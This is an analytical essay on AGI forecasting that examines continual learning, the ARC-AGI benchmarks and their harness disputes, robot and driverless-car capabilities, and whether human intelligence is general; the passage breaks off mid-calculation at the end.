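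Steve Newman asks how far a developer can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning training on so many tasks that little in the world remains unfamiliar. This strategy could succeed without much transfer between areas, but not, as Chollet objects, where the tasks keep changing.

Long projects are harder to learn through reinforcement learning. As Second Thoughts describes it, a model gets roughly one bit of information from each attempt, namely whether it succeeded. This is tolerable for a task of a few minutes, but a month-long project yields only one bit a month. The problem is manageable for software, where all the work happens on a computer, because developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel and agents work faster than people. It is much worse for opening a shop or running a clinical trial, where real-world events limit the pace and each failure costs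 money. Newman also wonders whether judgement learned in mathematics or coding would give a model a head start in messier fields, and whether people's judgement transfers similarly.

### Learning on the job

People cope with long projects partly because they learn during them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel based his 2025 case for longer timelines mainly on this ability. After many hours of trying language models on small production tasks for his show, he concluded that their work was often passable at first but never improved. A human assistant starts out worse in some ways, but notices mistakes, learns the employer's preferences and becomes valuable after some months. Patel compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one failed attempt and writing better instructions for the next. He gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a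 person by 2032.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, made a related argument in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best, while the other also does well after only 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models were like the first, but even more extreme. The Sokoban agents fit this description rather well. Sutskever expected a system that learns like a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

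Patel complains about continual learning, and Sutskever about sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. Second Thoughts connects the two by noting that a project supplies vastly less text than a model's training does, so a system that learns during a project must learn from very few examples. Newman says current models do everything in "their first hour on the job".

People usually reply that models can remember without changing. Until the next version comes out, they can keep a long record of the work in their context (the text a model can take into account at once) and write notes for themselves. Newman doubted in 2025 that this would work for large projects, partly because models can't set parts of their memory aside and recall them later as people do. He also suspected that examples in the context only help a model retrieve ideas from its training, citing models' poor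 results on ARC puzzles.

Evidence from 2026 has weakened both doubts. GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar ARC games in fewer moves than most people, especially when it can keep its earlier reasoning. It also completes week-long tasks, and METR excludes jobs that a user could simply split into independent pieces. A typical long task in its suite resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. A model with fixed weights can therefore keep track of at least a week's worth of human work. Retraining has also been frequent. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12.

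These results don't refute Patel's main point, because METR compares models with newcomers. It bases its task times on skilled professionals who know no more about a task's background than a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who had spent a year on the same software might finish in a day what takes a newcomer a week. A model's ability to match a new employee on a week's work is therefore no evidence of whether it would improve over a year.

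How much this delays AGI depends on what experience gives people. If it only made them five times as fast, models would make up the difference in 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the present rate, without learning anything on the job. If experience mainly teaches people which problems matter to their employer and which customers will accept a late delivery, longer horizons on tidy tasks won't replace it. The weak results on employees' own requests at OpenAI suggest that such knowledge matters, though vague requests and unfamiliar software could produce the same pattern.

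Retraining would have to get that knowledge out of individual workplaces. One proposal is to apprentice copies of a model to every occupation and then merge what they learn. Newman doubts that this would work, because a copy trained as an accountant and a copy trained as a therapist will have changed in different directions, and the accountant will also have learned confidential details about its clients. Leaving the knowledge in notes at each company avoids both problems. Someone could test whether notes are enough by giving a model the same new tasks at one company with and without six months of its own notes, then comparing the difference in performance with how much a human employee improves in six months.

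## What the ARC tests show about adapting to new problems

The ARC tests measure whether a system can work out the rules of a small task that nobody has explained to it. This is narrower than what a trial with six months of notes would measure, but it takes minutes rather than most of a year.

### From coloured grids to unexplained games

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first test, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one grid without a partner. In a typical easy puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with gaps. The second grid has the same outlines, but yellow fills the closed ones. The test-taker has to infer the rule, which differs from puzzle to puzzle, and draw the missing grid cell by cell. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

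ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format, but people take about 300 seconds per puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues presented it in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) as a challenge for the newer models that reason at length. A puzzle might have a strip of small shapes along one edge, in which a shape with one hole is red and a shape with two holes is blue. The test-taker has to realise that the strip is a key, count the holes in the larger shapes and recolour them to match.

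ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo moves and sometimes click a cell. In the public game ls20, the keys move a small block through a maze. Crossing a certain tile changes a pattern in the corner of the screen. To complete the level, the player has to make that pattern match the one on a door and then reach the door. Nobody tells the player any of this, or even that the game has a goal. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Random key presses win the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, but *ARC-AGI-3* limits their success rate to one in 10,000 on levels that aren't introductory.

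### Counting moves

The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on action efficiency, which means how few moves a player needs on first meeting a game. For each level a model completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 30 gets 11%. ARC Prize stops the attempt at about 50. It also limits the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels have more weight, so in a five-level game the last level makes up a third of the score. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

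The baseline comes from ten members of the public, who try each game without practice. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Only two of the ten need to complete a game for it to qualify, so when ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some ordinary people solved each one. A typical person would score much less than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, the same score that someone would get by finishing every level with about 1.4 times the baseline number of actions. GPT-6 Astra did better than the median person on 96% of levels, which looks more impressive if that median, like the baseline, covers only the people who succeeded.

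### The record so far

ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019. A year later, 913 teams entered the first competition, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. Progress was slow for several years. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. One new technique was test-time training, in which a system retrains itself on a puzzle's examples before answering. The report described ARC-AGI-1, still unbeaten on 5 December 2024, as "the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world", and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on it fifteen days after that date.

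The second test, released in March 2025, remained unsolved for about a year. Competition entries have to run offline on a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. The 2025 winner scored 24.03%, at about $0.20 per puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Large commercial models, which don't have to meet the competition's limits, had passed 85% earlier. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026.

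ARC-AGI-3 lasted little more than five months. When it launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. Astra's two scores followed in September, and other developers soon caught up:

| Model | Standard harness | Best score listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
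| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

### What a model may remember between moves

Each move in a game is a separate request to the model. The standard harness carries forward the model's reply, including any notes in it, but discards the private reasoning that came before it. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves that reasoning in a form outsiders can't read. It also uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long session.

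OpenAI had objected to the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to interpret the game afresh at every move. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI considered the test unrepresentative because it trains and sells its models to work with their reasoning intact. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

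The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5 because ARC Prize's official scores come from private games, which are considerably harder than the public ones.

ARC Prize had a good reason for keeping the harness simple, because the people who design a harness can put their own understanding of the games into it. In an early trial, a harness from researchers at Duke raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. In a reply to OpenAI quoted by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

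This seems the right place to draw the line. A person who forgot every thought between moves would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't learn. Since ARC Prize defines intelligence by learning, and learning requires remembering, the adapter gives the better estimate of how well Astra learns within a game. The standard harness measures how well a model writes down what it will need later. That is also useful to know, because on a job that lasts months, even a model that keeps its reasoning will eventually have to rely on notes or summaries. Fable 5.2 did this better than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were almost level at their best.

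The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's contribution. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games. With similar settings, Sol scored only 38.3%, on easier games than the ones on which Astra scored 99.9%, so most of the gap between their scores must come from the models themselves.

Other harnesses give the model more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, which has a model write a game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games without any change to the model. The score was raised partly by rerunning games that had scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and keeping the better result. Sol could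 apparently carry out each step of the investigation but needed the harness to organise the steps.

Astra does much of this organising without such instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted in April that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as had already happened with step-by-step reasoning. What a model can do with a harness may therefore show forecasters what the next model will do alone, provided the harness's help isn't specific to the test.

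### Signs of learning within a game

The best evidence that models adapt is what they write while playing. Marcus quotes Astra's notes on a game called s5i5: "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…" The model had made up this shorthand for the game to record the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of the mechanisms around it. It also worked out which control produced each change. Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and derived equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A system that only recognised old games would have little use for a new notation. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, was pleased to see them but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is.

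The learning also doesn't require any change to the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition system built on a freely available language model. In each game, the agent tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions. It then writes the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts to files that outlast its context. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card for nine hours. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a higher score for an agent that kept its history in an external log and wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

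Notes work well here partly because a game has at most a few dozen rules that matter, and the notes can contain all of them. An employee's knowledge of a company is much larger and harder to write down.

### Signs of preparation

Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks, and there is evidence that they did for the first two tests. ARC Prize gives models the coloured grids as numbers. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material, whether or not Google intended it.

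Developers can train a model for the test even when its puzzles are secret, if those puzzles closely resemble the public ones. They can have the model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the process millions of times. The secret puzzles then differ from the ones it trained on only in their details. The 2025 competition winner openly used artificial puzzles.

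ARC Prize tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by publishing only 25 games and making the 110 private ones deliberately different. One competitor told ARC Prize (2026) that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the private ones, so the two sets do seem to differ. Still, all the games share the same grid and controls, and a rich company could build thousands of similar games.

Scores on the two later tests can come apart dramatically:

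| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Models with nearly equal scores on ARC-AGI-2 differ by 70 points on another test of adaptation, which should not happen if ARC-AGI-2 measures a general ability to adapt. The harness may explain part of the gap, since ARC Prize's list doesn't show which one each model used. But OpenAI's recommended settings tripled Sol's score, and a similar gain would raise 2.6% to only about 8%. Perhaps Thinking Machines prepared Inkling for grid puzzles but not for games, while Anthropic prepared its model for both. Or the games may require exploration, which static puzzles don't test and some models do better.

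Researchers could find out by changing the format, giving Astra unfamiliar games that use spoken words or a deck of odd cards, and seeing whether it still needs fewer moves than the human baseline for each. OpenAI mentions a small piece of evidence of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game that came out after the model's training data ends. However, the game is a sequel, and plenty of advice about the original is online.

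### Small systems and large bills

The tests might also fail to isolate the ability they are supposed to measure. Very modest systems have solved a fair share of the puzzles:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TRM, a network with 7 million parameters | about 45% | about 8% |
| CompressARC, which uses no pretraining or outside data | 20–34% | about 4% |
| Vakde's small model, trained from scratch | 44% | 7% |
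| AlexNot, which has no neural network at all | – | 13.3% |
| A 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch | – | 35.7% |

ARC Prize gave awards to the first two of these systems in 2025. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which searches for the shortest program that explains a puzzle's examples. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of ordinary computing and costs $0.000035. None of these systems can do unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

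On the adaptation view they still matter, because they learn from so little, but they also show that a system can get a moderate score with very little of what most people mean by AGI. Vakde notes that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles. A solver has to combine familiar ideas in a new way, which takes real skill but involves a limited kind of novelty. No system in the table comes close to Chen's 91.25%, let alone does so on games.

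Chen's result is hard to interpret as a breakthrough in learning. Frieder, whose similar system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, attributes top scores to many complementary design and training choices, with "no silver bullet". Better starting models probably also account for a good part of the year's improvement. In an early round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, one prize-winning entry did best with all of its extra components turned off.

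ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* defends the games as a "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also require. But in many real tasks the goal is open to dispute and a wrong move can't be undone.

Astra also still differs from people in cost. The standard run cost $26,098 for the 55 games in the set for commercial models, or about $475 a game, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 a game. People finish most of the games in a few minutes. Astra needs few moves but a lot of computation, which the score doesn't include. The expense is unlikely to last, though. Frieder's system ran on one graphics card, and more reasoning often made Astra cheaper to run. At the medium setting, the standard run cost about $874 a game and scored only 38.6%, because the model wasted so many moves.

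Preparation probably explains a large part of the scores on the grid puzzles. Astra's play is much harder to explain that way, because the model has to discover the rules of each private game for itself and does so in fewer moves than most people who complete the game. No one yet knows how far the skill extends beyond small, tidy games.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the charge of a moved finish line

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. This looks convenient to a critic, because AI has beaten three tests with "AGI" in their names and the organisation has announced a harder one each time.

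Chollet and his colleagues had given their reasons before Astra appeared. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described the purpose of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, which it called "definitionally a moving target". As models improve, the old test no longer measures what they lack, so ARC Prize needs a new one. Taken literally, this purpose means the series ends when nobody can devise a task that people can do and AI can't. In the same report, ARC Prize wrote that machines able to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still well out of reach. It cited current models' dependence on human intelligence and their limited ability in unfamiliar fields as a key argument that they fell short of AGI. ARC Prize had announced the second test in the same post that reported o3's success, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A year later, ARC Prize (2025)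 wrote that AGI would still need new ideas.

The definition of AGI hasn't changed, and the demand for invention predates Astra's score. ARC Prize also stated in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 would mean matching human efficiency, on average, across private games that the system had never seen. Astra with the adapter essentially did that. ARC Prize never promised that beating the test would amount to AGI, but it should expect people to misunderstand a test with "AGI" in its name.

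Whether ARC-AGI-4 is a fair refinement will depend on its human baseline. Ordinary people solved every task in the second and third tests without training, but most of them would struggle to produce a new idea in a 20-minute session. If ARC-AGI-4 consists of small inventions that members of the public can manage, it will measure the same gap as before, between AI and typical people. If it requires ideas that only exceptional people have, it will compare AI with the best people instead, and ARC Prize will have raised its standard for AGI even if it keeps the phrase "any skill a human can". ARC Prize already accepts that AI can work through open problems once someone has formalised them, so the remaining gap may be in finding and posing the problem, which many professionals also rarely do.

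AI systems took five years to beat the first ARC test, at most 15 months to beat the second and just over five months to beat the third. Extrapolating from this pattern, ARC-AGI-4 would be beaten within a few months of its release, but the intervals partly reflect how much attention developers pay to ARC, which has grown enormously since 2019, and they don't show how many gaps are left. Forecasters can avoid both complacency and shifting standards by deciding, before the first scores come out, how far a success on ARC-AGI-4 would move their estimated date for AGI.

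## What robots and driverless cars show about physical skill

Yann LeCun would rather test AI in the physical world than in ARC games, where nothing has weight or can break. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he said that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without any training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, while any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He took this as a sign of a huge gap between understanding language and understanding the real world, as IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports. His test for a home robot would be whether it can do a new chore the first time someone asks. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun acted on this view by leaving Meta and raising a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models.

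The test measures both competence, or how well a machine does a task now, and speed of learning, or how much experience it needed to get there. A car could be safer than any teenager and still fail because it needed millions of miles of practice. A teenager with 20 hours of lessons would do badly on a test of competence alone. Someone forecasting AI's effect on jobs cares mostly about competence, whereas LeCun's argument about intelligence depends mainly on speed of learning.

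### Car parts, toy pianos and laundry

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November 2026. This type of model takes camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to take metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which adds that Google hasn't disclosed the number of trials, the task time or the line speed.

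Apollo 2 had been trained for this job. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had markedly improved the model's performance and that little of it was lost in the move to the real line, according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). The pilot is therefore evidence that the robot can do a job it has trained for, but it is little evidence of whether the robot could learn a chore on request.

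Whether 96% is good depends on what Google counted. If it counted single brackets, a set of ten would be complete only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists for *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a review for Epoch AI, and estimate that the picking robots already used in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time and may reach 99.9%. At 99.9%, 99 sets in 100 would be complete.

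The same model is much less reliable at some household movements. In laboratory tests, it closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, moved a hanging cup to a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. Its predecessor succeeded 0%, 29% and 0% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes closer to LeCun's test because it limits practice. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details, such as another melody to play on a toy piano.

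GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing the piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a moving cart and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Every model was perfect at walking to a goal. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts combined, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack.

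Moving around seems to be easier for machines than handling things. Rivière and Denain found that robots already deliver food and inspect remote sites commercially, while most object-handling tasks remain in the laboratory. In Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog, Claude Opus 4.7 working alone was about 20 times faster than the best human team at the tasks the teams had finished, yet the latest Claude models still struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely. A robot crossing a room mostly has to avoid touching things, but one loading a dishwasher has to touch them with the right force and at the right angle, and a small error can make a plate slip.

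### Unfamiliar homes and hours of practice

Factories can arrange the work around a robot, but homes differ from one another and keep changing. Rivière and Denain reviewed six household tasks in February 2026 and found good evidence of success in unfamiliar homes for only two, folding laundry and tidying up. The evidence for both came from the company Physical Intelligence.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, built around GPT-6 Astra, that does something close to what LeCun says is missing. A Unitree G1 robot first explored a kitchen it had never seen, and Astra used the recordings to build a three-dimensional model of the room. A person then told the robot, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The robot worked out from its stored images which drawer held the medicine, opened it and handed the medicine over. It also collected coffee bags and threw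 away spoiled milk, with no training specific to that kitchen.

HomeBody relies on ready-made skills such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. Astra selects which skill to use and where. The system can therefore do a new chore on request if the chore only requires combining these skills in a new way. Someone would have to add a scrubbing skill before it could clean a burnt pan.

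To teach a robot a new movement, a person usually operates it remotely through the task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. In September 2025, Holson published 15 challenges for household robots, such as using a key, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. Most of its tasks required less than nine hours of recordings each, and the robot succeeded about 52% of the time on average, according to Rivière and Denain.

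Nine hours is less than a teenager's 20 hours of driving lessons, but the robot learns a much narrower skill. Holson warns that it might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step toward generality seems to need about ten times as much data. Results from Google's early robot models suggest how much performance drops in unfamiliar situations. According to *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), RT-1 learned from 130,000 demonstrations and succeeded 97% of the time on more than 700 tasks from its training. Its successor RT-2, which also drew on a model trained on images and text, succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations.

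### A language model in control of a body

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper by itself, and that it briefly topped a robotics benchmark, ahead of models built for robotics. Robot makers had long assumed that a language model could plan a chore but would need a specialised model to carry out the movements. Language models now hold the top two places in an index run by Playground, a testing company. Its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures progress by the best system's odds of beating an older robot model, π0. Those odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the following three months.

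This is what the general-ability view would predict, since a broadly better model is also better at something its developers mostly didn't build it for. It is harder to explain on the physical-world view, at least in the version where a model that learned mainly from text should have very little grasp of how objects behave. But outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on. The company has rebuilt its humanoid robot laboratory, according to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), so some of the skill may come from practice with robots rather than transfer.

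The pattern of failures also partly supports the physical-world view. On RoboColiseum, a simulated test, four leading general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised model called Paimon at tasks like opening doors and pouring. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers added a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. 新智元 concludes that such models lack physical common sense. But a model that can write recipes presumably has information about what pot handles are for, so the problem may be in using that information at the right moment.

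Simulated tests leave out some of what makes physical work hard, especially the need to act quickly. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), the simulator paused while the model decided what to do next. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every two and a half to five seconds. Real cameras also get dirty, joints wear out and a dropped plate stays broken. Simulated tests can also understate what a model can do. Cloth is hard to simulate, so the laundry result may partly reflect the simulator.

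Berman and colleagues also tested a real robot dog, which was told to walk to a table marked with a blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. As with the pot, the model could probably have explained the problem in words.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars are the strongest evidence that a machine can match people at a demanding physical task. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference over so many miles, but the result depends on how Waymo chose the human drivers for comparison.

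The cars took far longer to learn to drive than a teenager does. They were on public roads in 2009, but Holson notes that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. A learner who drives for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. The cars also work only in areas that Waymo has chosen, so they don't meet LeCun's standard of being able to drive anywhere. Even within those areas, they can fail in unusual situations.

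On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

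These incidents hardly affect the crash statistics, but they show how a machine's competence can differ from a person's. Suppose a certain kind of roadblock occurs once in 10 million miles. Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 27 times in 270 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, so only about one driver in 17 would ever encounter it. Yet most people would handle it correctly on the first try, because they know what police officers are and why they might block a road. Waymo can fix each such failure in every car at once after it happens, which makes the fleet steadily safer but no better at understanding the next unexpected situation.

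### More data or a different kind of model

One explanation for the remaining gap is that robots lack data and good hardware. The company Generalist showed with its previous model that more pretraining data and computation improve a robot's later performance, and it now reports 99% reliability on tasks such as folding boxes (Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026). Holson says that touch sensors are expensive, delicate and much less advanced than cameras.

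Hardware probably matters less than it seems to. People record the training demonstrations by operating the robots remotely, so if a person can fold a shirt with the robot's grippers, the grippers are good enough for that task. Physical Intelligence's robots also have no force sensors. They estimate force from how much the fingers and the object visibly bend.

The data shortage looks expensive but possible to fix. Suppose a robot can learn a chore in one setting from nine hours of recordings, and making the skill general takes three more steps, each needing ten times as much data as the last. The chore then needs 9,000 hours of recordings, which a thousand robots working 16 hours a day would collect in just over half a day. The same robots would need about 18 months for a thousand chores with nothing in common, and much less if learning one chore helped with the next.

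LeCun argues that robots need a different kind of model, one that predicts the consequences of actions and so can learn from very few attempts. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, doesn't endorse that remedy, but he says in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. Berman and colleagues got mixed results when models had to plan a robot dog's whole route from a map. On an easy course, Claude Mythos Preview did well after a single practice example. On a longer one, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed any trials, even after 20 practice runs.

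Researchers could test the two explanations by training a robot model of fixed design on recordings from more and more homes, then trying it in homes that weren't in the recordings. If its success rate kept rising until the robot was reliable, a lack of data would have been the main obstacle. If the rate levelled off well short of that, while a new design learned the same chores from a few attempts, LeCun would have a much stronger case.

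The gains of autumn 2026 don't fit either explanation neatly. They came from better general models, apparently without a vast new collection of robot data or LeCun's architecture. This makes it less likely than it seemed a year ago that robots need a new kind of model to become competent. They may still need one to learn quickly, since even Astra fails at laundry after five practice attempts, while most people could do it without practice.

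### Whether AGI includes physical work

Many forecasters leave physical work out of AGI. One reason is that they define AGI by mental work. Another is that the consequences they worry about most, such as AI taking over AI research, would need few or no robots. Physical work also depends on factories, batteries and safety rules, which change at different rates, so a single date for both kinds of work would hide differences in when machines could do each. The case for including physical work is that people are paid to nurse, cook and repair things, and a machine that can't do these jobs doesn't match people at work in general.

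How much the choice matters depends on which precedent one trusts. Take Hassabis's estimate of 2028 or 2029 for the full range of human cognitive abilities as a starting point:

| Assumption about physical skill | Date it implies | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Playground's trend since September continues, and the best system can do nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark | late 2027 | none |
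| Holson is right that home robots are at least six years away | 2032 or later | at least 3 to 4 years |
| Robots take as long as Waymo did to get from early tests to paying customers, starting from HomeBody | 2041 | 12 to 13 years |

Playground's projection extends three months of unusually fast progress, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Holson's estimate fell from 15 years to six after a few months of results, so it could easily change again. Waymo had to convince the public that a two-ton car was safe, and a slow robot on wheels may not need to meet as strict a standard. But none of the three covers plumbing or surgery, so a definition that includes all physical work would put AGI later than the table suggests.

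The delay also depends on whether one capable robot is enough to meet the definition of AGI. Software can spread to millions of computers within days of its release, but each robot has to be manufactured. A definition that requires only that a machine *can* do the work could be met years before one that requires machines to have taken over most of it.

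## Whether human intelligence is general and whether AI already matches it

Forecasters who argue over whether AGI should include physical work usually agree that human intelligence is general and that a machine should match it. On a podcast in December 2025, Yann LeCun denied that human intelligence is general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said "there is no such thing as general intelligence", arguing that the phrase only means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough positions to search far ahead. In Sullivan's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, he says people feel that their intelligence is general because they can handle the problems they can imagine and never notice the many they can't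 imagine.

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considered a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, even if it wasn't good at everything. He compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He accepted that a finite system has to specialise to some degree. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

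LeCun answered that what matters is efficiency, not what a brain could compute in principle. A person with unlimited pen and paper could work through any computation, but for most problems this would be hopelessly slow. He also offered a count. Suppose the optic nerve carries a million signals, each either on or off, and a visual task consists of answering yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. Suppose also that a brain has 100 trillion connections, each storing 32 bits:

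- possible patterns: 2^1,000,000
- possible tasks: 2^(2^1,000,000)
- tasks that some setting of the brain could perform: at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15)

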